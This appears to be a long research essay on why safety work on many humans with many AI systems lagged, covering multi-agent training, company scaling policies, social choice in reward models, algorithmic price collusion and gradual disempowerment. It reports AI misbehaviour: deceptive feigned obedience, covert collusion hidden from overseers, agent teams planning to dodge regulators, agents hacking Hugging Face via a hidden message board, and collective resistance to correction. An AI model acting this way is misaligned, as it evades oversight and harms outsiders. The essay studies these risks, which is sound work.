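The turn has no exact date. OpenAI published GPT-3 in mid-2020, at about the time ARCHES came out, and released ChatGPT in November 2022. Dividing the period at ChatGPT leaves roughly two and a half years before the turn and two years after it. A division at GPT-3 would leave nothing earlier to compare. But ChatGPT is a late marker, because Open Philanthropy's call of October 2021 was already about deep learning and included work on truthful and honest AI, which mostly concerns language models.

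### Safety work on interacting agents before ChatGPT

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, wrote six posts on the subject between 2020 and 2021 under the title *Shaping safer goals*. He called the ideas "speculative brainstorming". The first post, *Multi-agent safety* (2020), is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities like a person's, and how developers might produce it by training many agents together in a virtual world. The argument goes as follows:

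1. General skills require a long series of tasks at the right level of difficulty, which people would struggle to design by hand. Agents that compete with each other supply the tasks themselves, because each one's progress makes life harder for the rest.
2. Suppose the agents earn rewards for gathering virtual food. To get more of it, they may learn to communicate, form coalitions or work out the physics of their world, although nobody rewarded them for any of this.
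3. They may also pick up lasting motives, such as a desire to amass resources, because these were useful in almost every situation.
4. Developers then train an agent briefly for a real job, such as running a company. It might lose its desire for resources. Or it might work out that the best way to get them is to feign obedience until it has more power.

Ngo thought the second outcome in step 4 was more likely because it requires only one extra inference, while the first requires removing a motive that training had long reinforced. He suggested introducing human instructions into the virtual world much earlier, giving large rewards for following them, and choosing instructions that went against what the agents already wanted. A commenter objected that the agents might learn to obey only because obedience helped them survive. Ngo agreed this was a concern but hoped that introducing the instructions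 a fifth of the way through training, instead of near the end, would help.

Even "Multi-agent safety", a post written well before ChatGPT, was hardly about multi/multi delegation. Its scenario involves many agents, but the danger comes from the goals any one of them develops, and the people giving instructions never disagree with each other.

Ngo did address that case in January 2021, in *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety*. The seventh claim, which is Critch's, is that poor coordination between deployed AI systems is a major source of existential risk even if each system is aligned with its user. Ngo thought all eight claims deserved more investigation, but he had seen "little compelling explanation" of how interactions between aligned systems could end in catastrophe. One reader went further, arguing that the four claims about deployment were reasons for people in AI governance to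 care about multiple systems, and saw no need for technical alignment research to change. Ngo replied that someone might trust one copy of a system without trusting a thousand copies working together. ChatGPT was released almost two years later, so it cannot have caused these doubts.

The last post in the sequence dates from October 2021. In August 2022, Ngo published *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, a report on how AGI might come to pursue goals that people do not want. The page for *Multi-agent safety* lists 20 posts and comments that link to it: eight from 2020, eight from 2021, three from 2022 and one from April 2025. The gap between 2022 and 2025 fits the language-model explanation but is weak evidence for it. The decline began in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and forum posts usually attract fewer links as they age. Several of the early links came from Ngo's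 own posts.

Ngo had described a long phase of general training followed by a short phase on particular tasks, with GPT-3 as the closest existing example, and companies later built their chatbots in much the same way. But language models got their general skills from text that people had written, so developers didn't need a virtual society of competing agents, and the dangers of such a society became less pressing. This is the best support I can find in the record for the language-model explanation, although it concerns research that was never aimed at multi/multi problems.

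### What changed after 2022

Multi/multi work in the strict sense was rare in both periods. None of the eight test environments compared above qualifies, whether released before or after ChatGPT. Critch had found very little such work in 2020, and most earlier research agendas had ignored the subject, so the turn to language models did not interrupt a growing field.

Research on several AI systems without human stakeholders didn't shrink after ChatGPT either. The Cooperative AI Foundation's grants to institutions rose in 2023, and the Melting Pot contest, GovSim and the Concordia Contest all appeared within two years after ChatGPT's release.

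Language models could still explain the lack of multi/multi work, because research takes time. The agendas of 2019 to 2021 would have started to produce results in about 2022 to 2024, just as language models took over. Without language models, multi/multi work might have grown instead of staying flat. Nothing in the record rules this out, but for it to be true, some researchers must have started on multi/multi problems, or been about to, and then switched to language models. Ngo is the closest example, but he had changed topic before ChatGPT.

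Slow publication also distorts the comparison. Lewis Hammond of the Cooperative AI Foundation gave a talk called *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, probably in late 2023, since the British government was setting up its AI Safety Institute at the time. He planned to circulate a draft report before Christmas and to propose multi-agent safety tests to the new institute. The report came out in February 2025, so a count that stops in December 2024 leaves out a project that was well under way a year earlier.

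### How a company evaluates one model

In a per-model evaluation, a company decides which abilities would be dangerous, tests a model for them, and uses the results to decide whether to continue training it or release it. Anthropic (2023) set out one of the first such frameworks in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023. It sorts models into AI safety levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Anthropic put its model at the time, Claude 2, at level 2. The procedure for level 3 has three parts:

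1. **Threshold.** A model reaches level 3 if access to it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it shows early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. For the second condition, Anthropic set the bar at 50% success on a list of tasks.
2. **Tests.** Anthropic tests a model each time its "effective compute" grows fourfold, and every three months to catch improvements from later training and tools. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms.
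3. **Decision.** If the model triggers the warning and the security measures for the next level are ready, training can go on. If they are not ready, Anthropic pauses and investigates. Before releasing a level 3 model, it must also have experts try, and fail, to get seriously dangerous help from it.

The tests are meant to trigger early, with a sixfold safety margin. If a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, the warning is set at 100. A model tested at 99 units passes, and its next test comes at 396, still short of 600.

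Anthropic used the model as the unit throughout the policy, which it limited to large-scale devastation "directly caused by an AI model" that would not have happened otherwise. In a footnote, Anthropic excluded "broader societal processes where AI may play an indirect role" as important but outside the document's scope. Critch's story of companies that automate until people run out of farmland and water describes such a process.

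Anthropic also excluded other advanced AI systems when measuring how much risk a model adds. This was reasonable, because otherwise any company could excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a competitor's, but it meant assessing each model as if it were the only one of its kind. Anthropic mentions groups of models only in passing, saying that it could be hard to predict what "a large collection of models working together" can do.

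Much of this testing was sensible. A company can test its own model before release but not its competitors' unreleased ones, and a single model might be enough to help someone make a biological weapon. The language-model explanation depends on whether such testing displaced other work. There was probably too little of it to displace much, since Delaney and colleagues counted only nine company papers on safety evaluations.

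The frameworks may have had more effect later. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research institute, describes such frameworks as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. If regulators also focus on single models, companies will have a lasting reason to hire people to test them.

Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, and version 3.0 took effect in February 2026, followed by version 3.4 in July. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds public roadmaps for safety work and Risk Reports, which assess the overall risk from the company's models together with its safeguards. One analysis may now cover a broad category of models. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes "fundamental destabilization of global systems", which is closer to what worried Critch and Krueger.

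The largest change is that Anthropic now assumes the level of risk depends on many developers. If one of them paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. This reasoning resembles Critch's argument about competitive pressure, but Anthropic uses it to justify promising less on its own. It separates what it will do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its capability thresholds still deal with subjects such as weapons, sabotage and automated research, not with how one company's agents behave among another's.

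### Cheaper experiments on groups

Language models also made it much easier to experiment on groups of agents. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) report a small driving experiment. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, which they describe as requiring drivers to pull over to the left. GPT-4 wrote the training examples, and people checked them. Ordinary copies of the model failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations (5%), while the specially trained pair failed in 31 of 40 (77.5%).

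The experimenters chose rules that clash, so the failure rate is weak evidence of how often real cars would get in each other's way. But neither model drove badly by the rules it had learned, and testing either one alone could have missed the problem. The experiment also took far less work than Melting Pot.

Researchers could now study collusion in this way too. In *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (2024), Sumeet Motwani and colleagues asked whether AI agents could pass each other information without an overseer noticing. Models at the time were mostly incapable of advanced forms of this, and the researchers thought that monitoring and ordinary security would probably contain the risk. But they saw a rapid increase in ability with GPT-4, so they recommended testing later models continually and published their tests for others to use.

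*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open problems, discusses the same work. It reports that agents could communicate covertly without any explicit incentive, and even when instructed not to. They need not intend to deceive anyone, since covert messages may help them do a task together. By 2024, a survey devoted to language models had a section on collusion, which is evidence against the idea that the turn to language models pushed the subject aside.

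The 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues has 44 authors, and at least four of its 13 case studies use language models. Its three kinds of failure are miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Ana's buying and delivery assistants miscoordinate if they send the lorry to different yards, and the timber suppliers' agents collude if they keep prices high together. The report defines conflict broadly, as any result among agents with partly different goals that could have been better for at least one of them without making the others worse off. Hammond and colleagues expect better AI to reduce miscoordination, but conflict and collusion may get worse because more capable agents are also better at pursuing selfish ends.

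They also list seven risk factors, which can contribute to any of these failures:

| Risk factor | What can go wrong | An example from the timber market |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Private information leads to deception or failed deals | A supplier's agent exaggerates how many buyers it has |
| Network effects | A small change in the agents or their connections alters the whole group | One wrong price spreads through agents that copy each other |
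| Selection pressures | Training and competition favour undesirable behaviour | Owners keep whichever assistant bids most ruthlessly |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to each other create feedback loops | Each bid triggers a higher one |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make promises that others believe | No assistant spares the forest because each expects the rest to cheat |
| Emergent agency | A group has abilities or goals that no member has | The assistants corner the market, though none could do so alone |
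| Multi-agent security | Connections between agents create new openings for attack | A hacked delivery assistant sends false orders to the others |

Several of these examples are multi/multi, meaning they involve many humans and many AI systems. The report cites ARCHES for the point that aligning each agent with its own user will not prevent conflict if the users' interests diverge. Hammond and colleagues agree that researchers had neglected such risks. They attribute this to the rarity of advanced multi-agent systems and the unsolved problems of single-agent systems, and do not mention a turn to language models as a cause.

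### The same model alone and in an organisation

By 2026, AI companies were studying groups of agents as well. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Anthropic researchers, compares single agents with teams built from the same model. It defines an AI organisation as a group of agents with different roles that communicate and work towards a common goal.

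In each of the 12 tasks, the most profitable course was likely to harm somebody. In ten, a consultancy's agents emailed each other and wrote a proposal for a client. Each scenario came from a real enforcement action by an American federal agency. In the other two, a team of coding agents built software. One program recommended news articles, and false stories were likely to attract more views. The other decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget.

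In the consultancy tasks, the researchers told the single agent which roles the organisation had and asked it to simulate the discussion before writing its proposal. A language model then graded the proposals for business value and for ethics, which meant keeping to the principles on which Anthropic trains its Claude models. For the software, the researchers could measure the outcome directly by counting false articles or missed cases of sepsis.

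With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations scored higher on business and lower on ethics than single agents, on average. In one scenario, a bank wanted to make more money from consumer loans. The single agent scored 0.1 out of 1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the organisation scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics. Shen and colleagues write on Anthropic's alignment blog that the single agent refused to pursue the most profitable customers because that would be predatory lending. The organisation proposed finding customers in poor areas and offering them loans that refinanced automatically, and added a plan to avoid regulators' attention.

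Single agents refused more often, and a refusal could earn a perfect ethics score. But when Shen and colleagues left out the refusals, 78% of the gap in the consultancy tasks remained. They also had people rate 74 of the proposals without knowing which kind of system had written them. These raters gave the organisations 0.38 and the single agents 0.72. That gap is large, but smaller than the one between the model's grades of 0.42 and 0.85.

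The transcripts suggest two causes. Managers split the work into narrow jobs, so an agent searching the web or projecting revenue never considered the whole plan. When an agent did raise an ethical concern, others ignored its emails and later left it out of the conversation. Coding agents that were supposed to review each other's work tended to run the existing tests and approve it.

The results depended heavily on the model. The table gives the organisations' ethics score minus the single agents', on a scale from 0 to 1, for Opus 4.1 and the newer Opus 4.5:

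| Task | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| News recommendations | −0.142 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 |

Opus 4.5 nearly closed the gap between single agents and organisations in two of the three settings. In the third, both improved by the same amount. Two OpenAI models showed no general gap, partly because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone.

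These results give some support to both sides of the argument over priorities. The Opus 4.1 results support Critch, because a model that behaved well alone did not reliably do so in a group. The Opus 4.5 results support those who wanted to solve the single-system case first, because better training of the model removed most of the problem in the consultancy. The news task is a reason not to rely on such training alone, and without testing the groups, nobody would have known in which tasks the problem remained.

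### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Three months after that study, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity evaluation. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), Anderson describes how agents that were supposed to work separately set up a hidden message board and shared ways of breaking in. Some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing so. OpenAI cleared the first board without noticing what it was, and the agents eventually set up another.

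An evaluation of one agent could not have shown how the group would develop. But OpenAI had deliberately switched off its monitoring for these tests and was using models that were less likely to refuse cyberattacks, so the incident is weaker evidence of what ordinary monitoring would have missed. The agents that found the board were also probably already looking for ways to cheat. Anderson works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which exists to promote this kind of research, and he acknowledges that some of his conclusions are speculative.

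As broader evidence, he notes that safety properties can disappear when agents form a group. He cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that agents that each accept correction can resist it collectively. This is close to the single/multi control problem, for which Critch and Krueger offered no research direction in 2020. According to Anderson, the documents that companies publish about new models still contained almost no multi-agent tests in August 2026, apart from some basic ones for Claude Opus 5 and a simulated contest between businesses.

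The incident also revived Ngo's question of how training among other agents shapes an agent's goals. OpenAI believes its agents deferred to each other partly because it had trained them to work under another agent's direction. Ngo had expected such effects to come from training in virtual worlds full of competitors, but here they seem to have come from training language models to cooperate.

Experts had begun to treat the subject separately by then. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts published in June 2026, lists multi-agent risks as a separate category. One participant feared that people would lose track of millions of interacting agents. Another thought such systems mostly made other risks worse.

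Neither the Anthropic study nor the Hugging Face incident is a full multi/multi case. Each consultancy served one client, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face all belonged to OpenAI. The borrowers and Hugging Face could be harmed, but they had no agents of their own in the interaction. One developer could also inspect every agent and shut them all down. If rival workshops bought their assistants from ten different companies, no company would have all the records or the authority to stop the others.

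## Comparison with other safety problems close to economics

The discipline explanation holds that machine-learning researchers left many-human, many-AI safety alone because its problems are familiar ones in economics. An example is ten companies' products competing with a result that nobody can stop. If so, researchers would also have left alone other safety problems that depend just as much on economics, such as how one AI system should serve people who disagree and how pricing algorithms learn to keep prices high.

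### One system and several people who disagree

Under a theorem by John Harsanyi, long known to economists, an agent serving two people with different wishes should give each person's utility a fixed weight and maximise the weighted sum. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, showed that this rule can fail when the two people also disagree about facts.

In their example, Alice and Bob share a robot that will divide a cake. Each values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 by their own beliefs, so both prefer this bet to sharing.

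A robot with fixed weights cannot carry out the bet. If Alice's weight is *w* and Bob's is 1 − *w*, the robot compares three options after it sees the cake:

- everything to Alice: 30*w*
- half each: 20*w* + 20(1 − *w*) = 20
- everything to Bob: 30(1 − *w*)

The colour does not appear in these sums. The robot could switch between giving Alice the whole cake and giving it to Bob only if those two options tied for best. They are equal only when *w* is one half, when each is worth 15, less than the 20 from sharing.

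In Critch and Russell's solution, the robot multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what it then observes. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the weights become nine to one in Alice's favour, and she gets the cake. If a second red cake arrived after the same predictions, the weights would become 81 to one.

Over time, such a robot increasingly serves whoever predicts better. Both people want this beforehand, because each expects to be right, but Bob may want a different robot after the second red cake. The theorem also assumes that the two know each other's beliefs and have finished learning from the disagreement, which Critch and Russell call a critical assumption. Critch and Krueger later cited the result in ARCHES under direction 24, on finding plans that people can accept even when they cannot agree on the facts.

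A robot also has to find out what people want, and they may mislead it. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) studied a robot that helps several people and must learn their goals by watching them. In a second paper, at a NeurIPS workshop on cooperative AI in December 2020, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues showed how easily one person can steer such a robot.

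The weakness is that a common family of learning methods copies the average of what people demonstrate. Suppose Ana and her partner Ben each want 60% of their timber to be oak, and their other partner, Cleo, wants 30%. If all three demonstrate honestly, the assistant buys 50% oak. To bring the average down to 30%, Cleo would have to demonstrate buying 3 × 30 − (60 + 60) = −30% oak. Since she can't buy a negative amount, she buys none, and the average falls to 40%. Fickinger and colleagues proved that a computer can find the best lie quickly, so the difficulty of the calculation can't be relied on to prevent this.

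They connect this to Gibbard's theorem, a result in voting theory. Roughly, it implies that a decision procedure is safe from such manipulation only if it lets one person choose, restricts the outcome to two possibilities, or picks at random between procedures like these. They get around this by making people lose something when they lie. If Cleo has to build furniture from the timber she uses for her demonstration, pretending to hate oak leaves her worse off.

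They use β for the importance of these direct consequences relative to what the robot does later. If rewards are whole numbers and misleading the robot can gain a person at most *M*, honesty is always best once β is greater than *M*. A smaller β can still reduce the incentive to lie. In a vote with three people and three options, a third of the possible preferences give a voter some reason to lie when β is 0, but only a ninth do when β is 1. This is less encouraging for chatbots, since someone paid to compare a chatbot's answers is rarely affected by the one she picks.

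Stuart Russell co-wrote all three papers, and Critch co-wrote two of them. So a very small group of computer scientists was using bargaining and voting theory for AI safety before or around the time ARCHES came out.

### Three voters and one reward score

Language models gave the subject a practical case. Companies usually train them with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a "reward model" learns to give each answer a score that predicts their choices, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce answers with high scores. If people disagree, the reward model still has to combine their conflicting choices into one score for each answer.

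Suppose the three partners are training their assistant to choose timber, and they rank the options like this:

| Partner | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Oak | Ash | Pine |
| Ben | Ash | Pine | Oak |
| Cleo | Pine | Oak | Ash |

Ana and Cleo prefer oak to ash, Ana and Ben prefer ash to pine, and Ben and Cleo prefer pine to oak. Each partner is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a loop, known as a Condorcet cycle. No single score can represent these majority preferences, because it would have to put oak above ash, ash above pine and pine above oak. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that a reward model can represent the majority's preferences if and only if there is no such cycle.

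The usual training method also cares about the size of each majority. It assumes that people prefer *x* to *y* with probability

1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−(*r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*)))

where *r* is the score. To match a two-thirds majority, the scores must differ by the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. Going once round the circle would take three such steps, or about 2.08, but anyone who goes round a circle of numbers and returns to the start has a total difference of zero. The best available compromise is to give oak, ash and pine the same score. The reward model then predicts that people are evenly split on every pair, when in fact every pair has a clear majority.

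This is an instance of a general result. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that, with enough data and no restriction on the scores, this training ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count, which measures how often people prefer an answer to a randomly chosen alternative. Oak wins two-thirds of its comparisons with ash and one-third of those with pine, so its Borda count is one half, and ash and pine have the same count.

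An exact tie would rarely survive in practice because, as *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) points out, chance in the training would probably leave one option slightly ahead. Further training then enlarges the lead by multiplying the original probability of each answer by *e*^(*kr*), where *k* measures how strongly the developer optimises for *r*. With a lead of 0.1 in *r* and a *k* of 50, the factor for the favoured option is 148 times as large as for its rivals. Chance has then settled a disagreement among three people without any of them knowing that there was a decision to make.

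The assistant could instead choose at random. If it always picks oak, two of the three partners will prefer an assistant that picks pine. If it picks each wood a third of the time, no other policy can beat it on average. Voting theorists call this a maximal lottery. Nash learning from human feedback trains a model against competing versions of itself to look for such a mixture. A mixture suits a workshop that buys wood every week better than it suits a decision that people can make only once.

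How often cycles occur is less certain. Liu and colleagues proved that with three or more people, the chance of at least one cycle quickly approaches certainty as the number of answers grows. Their proof assumes that each person draws a ranking at random, though some rankings may be much more likely than others. People who share a language and a culture probably agree more than this assumption implies. A cycle among a thousand answers may also involve only bad ones. The chance that some answer beats every other falls more slowly than the chance of having no cycles, and with three people, a hundredfold increase in answers cuts it only about tenfold.

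A reward model can also go wrong without a cycle. Suppose three people out of five prefer oak to ash, and someone adds a second ash that everyone likes slightly less than the original. If a first place earns two points and a second place earns one, oak gets 6 points from the three people who rank it first. The original ash gets 3 points from them and 4 from the other two people, so it now wins by 7 to 6, even though nobody has changed their mind about oak and ash. This matters for language models because they produce many near-copies of the same answer.

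Choosing another voting rule would not remove the need for judgement. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options in which three well-known rules each pick a different winner.

The theory is also unsettled on some points. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* concludes that standard training can fail to choose an option that beats every other in a direct vote. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Xiao and colleagues that training does follow majority preferences if a single person labels each comparison. The two findings rest on different assumptions about who labels which comparisons, so how engineers collect data can change the voting rule that training applies.

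### Who brought social choice to language models

By 2024, work on several people and one AI system was appearing at the main machine-learning conferences. Conitzer and colleagues published at ICML. At NeurIPS, Luise Ge and colleagues published *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, and Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues presented PRISM, a dataset of how people from many countries judge language models. At FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability, Saffron Huang and colleagues, several of them at Anthropic, described *Collective Constitutional AI*, in which members of the public helped write the principles for training a model.

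Machine-learning reviewers accepted papers that used voting theory, which is at least as far from ordinary machine learning as the theory of markets is. This is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the discipline explanation. However, reviewers may have rejected other papers that never became public, so the acceptances alone cannot show that the barrier was low.

The weaker claim that distance between fields slows work down fits better. In 2024, Conitzer and colleagues still described the necessary background as coming from "so far mostly disjoint communities". They also noted little work connecting computational social choice to the alignment of modern AI, even though that field had held a workshop every two years since 2006. Five of the paper's twelve authors worked in departments of philosophy or mathematics, and the paper grew out of a December 2023 workshop in Berkeley that brought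 researchers from these fields together.

Many of the people who did the work already knew both fields. Ariel Procaccia, a co-author of the 2026 survey, and Conitzer were computer scientists who had studied voting for years, so they did not have to learn economics to work on alignment. They needed a part of a machine-learning system where their theorems applied. The reward model was one, because every company that trained a chatbot on human comparisons was already running a kind of election.

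The same researchers knew enough game theory to go on to study many people with many AI systems. Conitzer and colleagues discuss this case in a short section, comparing it to a group that cannot agree on a restaurant and splits up so that everyone eats somewhere they like. Different populations could likewise have their own AI systems. But those systems might come into conflict, so they end by suggesting that it may be best to avoid having several AIs with competing goals, or at least to design them so that conflict is less likely. One shared system is the natural solution for a researcher who works with voting rules, but Critch and Krueger expected people to build more than one.

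### Pricing algorithms that learn to collude

Economists were experimenting with competing algorithms when ARCHES came out. The best-known study is *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, which Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020. It simulated a market where each seller set prices with Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate of the profit each price brings in each situation. The algorithms had access to recent prices but could not send messages, and nobody programmed them to cooperate.

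The pricing algorithms learned to charge more than the competitive price. When economists forced one algorithm to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and then both gradually raised their prices again. The algorithms had learned to punish undercutting, which is how human cartels hold together, so the high prices did not come only from a failure to learn how to compete.

The economists measured collusion by where profits fall between competition and monopoly:

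(actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

If Ana's timber suppliers would each earn 10 under competition and 20 as a monopoly, and they each earn 18 using their algorithms, the result is 0.8. This single number makes experiments easy to compare, and the simulation runs on an ordinary computer.

Stephanie Assad and three other economists then looked for the same effect at German petrol stations, which must report their price changes to the authorities. The economists could not see which stations used pricing software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted the software. This evidence comes from a real market, but it depends on the economists having identified the right stations.

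The petrol study is closer to multi/multi delegation than any test environment that AI researchers built between 2019 and 2024. Each station's owner is a stakeholder with a separate algorithm. The algorithms do what their owners want, and drivers pay more as a result. An engineer who tested one station's software alone would find that it works well. The harm is much smaller than human extinction, but it has the same structure as the harm Critch and Krueger worried about.

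Economists did the founding work and published it in economics journals, though computer scientists also contributed. In 2024, for example, Jason Hartline and colleagues proposed a way for regulators to check a seller's pricing data for signs of collusion. The same year, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer, who work across economics and computer science, repeated the pricing experiment with language models.

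AI safety researchers used "collusion" too, but usually to mean AI models helping each other evade a single developer's supervision. Collusion between rival firms' systems became a standard part of the safety literature only with broader work such as the 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues.

This case supports the discipline explanation better than social choice does, because economists worked on the problem while most safety researchers left it to them. It also suggests that multi/multi work may be less scarce than it appears, since a search limited to machine-learning conferences would miss one of the best-developed experiments on competing algorithms with different owners.

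But it does not show that economics put safety researchers off. Competition authorities already existed to deal with price-fixing, so a safety researcher could reasonably have thought that petrol prices were the authorities' responsibility. Calvano and his colleagues needed only a textbook market and a learning algorithm that was already decades old, not a large benchmark or a language model. Safety researchers who wanted to study rival owners with rival algorithms could have used the same simple tools in 2020.

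### Human-compatible equilibria as mathematics

Direction 29 in ARCHES, on human-compatible equilibria, is the multi/multi direction closest to economic theory. It builds on program equilibrium, an idea that Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2004, in which each player's program can read the other's code before it acts. If the players submit *P* and *Q* and receive *u*₁(*P*, *Q*) and *u*₂(*P*, *Q*), the pair is a program equilibrium if

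- *u*₁(*P*′, *Q*) ≤ *u*₁(*P*, *Q*) for every other program *P*′
- *u*₂(*P*, *Q*′) ≤ *u*₂(*P*, *Q*) for every other program *Q*′

Players who can read each other's code can cooperate in cases where they would otherwise cheat. Suppose Ana and a supplier agree on a deal. If both honour it, each gets 3. If both cheat, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the other gets nothing. When neither can see inside the other, each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Now suppose each submits a program that honours the deal if the other program is an exact copy of itself and cheats otherwise. Each gets 3. If one player switched to a different program, the other's program would cheat and the player who switched would get at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

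Ana is a person, so she cannot submit a copy of the supplier's program. A human-compatible equilibrium (*H*, *P*, *Q*) therefore requires *P* to be a program that predicts very accurately how the human, *H*, would play against the AI system, *Q*.

The difficulty is in the words "every other program". In a simpler deal, Ana's workshop gets 3 if she follows through and nothing if she does not. A good model of Ana predicts that she follows through 95 times out of 100, so the workshop can expect 2.85 per deal. Replacing her with software that never forgets would raise this to 3, a gain of 0.15 per deal before counting the wages saved, so no equilibrium includes Ana.

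Critch and Krueger give three reasons why people may lose such comparisons: they may be too slow, they may make worse decisions, and they cannot show what is in their minds. The third can hurt Ana even if she honours every deal, because the supplier's software can verify another program's code but not her intentions. One trivial exception is a game that rewards only players who can prove they are human. Critch and Krueger ask whether this is the only kind of game in which a person is irreplaceable in practice.

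It is a good question, but it gave an experimenter much less to work with than a reward model did:

| | Reward model | Human-compatible equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| What the researcher starts with | People's choices between pairs of answers | A game, a program that imitates a person, and an AI system that can read the program |
| What the work produces | A score for each answer | A claim that nobody gains by replacing the person |
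| How to check it | Compare its predictions with choices kept out of the training data | Rule out every possible replacement |
| Immediate use to a company | A more helpful chatbot | None that is obvious |

No finite experiment can test every program, so the full claim needs a proof. A researcher could still start with a small game, a cognitive model of a person and a fixed list of 20 replacements. The result would be modest and would depend heavily on how well the model imitated a person.

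None of this would have stopped theorists, who kept working on program equilibrium. In 2024, Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer analysed equilibria between programs that simulate each other, with no human player. Researchers were therefore working on the game theory in direction 29, but without the human it involves. Including the human takes cognitive science as well as game theory and logic, and few people are trained in all three. This is a kind of barrier between disciplines, but researchers had already overcome the part that involves economics.

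### *Gradual Disempowerment*

In January 2025, David Krueger returned to the concerns of ARCHES with different co-authors: Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan and David Duvenaud. Their paper, *Gradual Disempowerment*, describes how humanity could lose control without any AI system rebelling or any developer making a dramatic mistake.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the observation that institutions serve people partly because they need them. People have deliberate ways to influence institutions, such as voting and choosing what to buy. They also have influence simply because nothing would work without them. The paper follows what happens to both kinds of influence in three areas:

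- **The economy.** Companies need workers, and workers spend their wages on what they want. If AI does most of the work, people earn a smaller share of income and have less say over what the economy produces.
- **Culture.** People have always made and passed on ideas, stories and customs. If AI systems make more of them and choose which ones spread, culture can drift away from what is good for people.
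- **The state.** Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that can get its revenue and its labour from AI has less reason to listen to citizens, much as some oil-rich states can afford to ignore theirs.

When people lose influence in one area, their losses in other areas get worse. Companies that no longer need workers can spend money on changing the law, and it is easier to hand public offices to AI systems when people see human judgement as outdated. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could lose their influence permanently, and that this would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody had planned it.

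Critch had made a related forecast in 2020. He expected that once companies were selling powerful AI aligned with individual users, society would become too complicated and too fast for people to follow, and only other algorithms could hold these AI systems to account. He did not want to leave the design of that "algorithmic government" to future AI systems, because people would then be less able to judge whether the systems' answers were reasonable. He recommended computational social choice as the part of computer science best prepared for the task.

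*Gradual Disempowerment* relies on history, economics and political science, and has no theorem, experiment or dataset. Kulveit and colleagues call for ways to measure how much influence people still have, limits on the influence of AI, stronger democratic institutions, and basic research on how to keep a whole civilisation, and not only its AI systems, aligned with human interests. Some of this could become technical work, such as tracking the share of a company's decisions that people still make. But the paper does not supply an environment or a formal problem to start on.

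One can object, as Ngo did to earlier versions of the argument, that it is unclear how AI systems could lead their users to disaster while doing what those users want. If Ana's assistant is aligned with her, she can ask it whether she is losing control of her business, and it will tell her. But a warning may not help. If every workshop that keeps human buyers goes bankrupt, Ana has to automate or close even if she understands the problem. To avoid that choice, she needs an agreement with the other workshops, or a law. The argument depends heavily on how easily people with good AI advisers could reach such an agreement, which is an open question.

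The explanation based on discipline does not fully fit this paper, because Krueger and Duvenaud are professors of machine learning and the subject did not keep them away. ICML also accepted a version as a position paper in 2025, a year after it accepted the one by Conitzer and colleagues. But when machine-learning researchers returned to the problem, they wrote about wages, taxes and culture, and did not train or test anything. This suggests that the lack of an obvious next step using their own skills was a bigger obstacle than any unwillingness to read economics.

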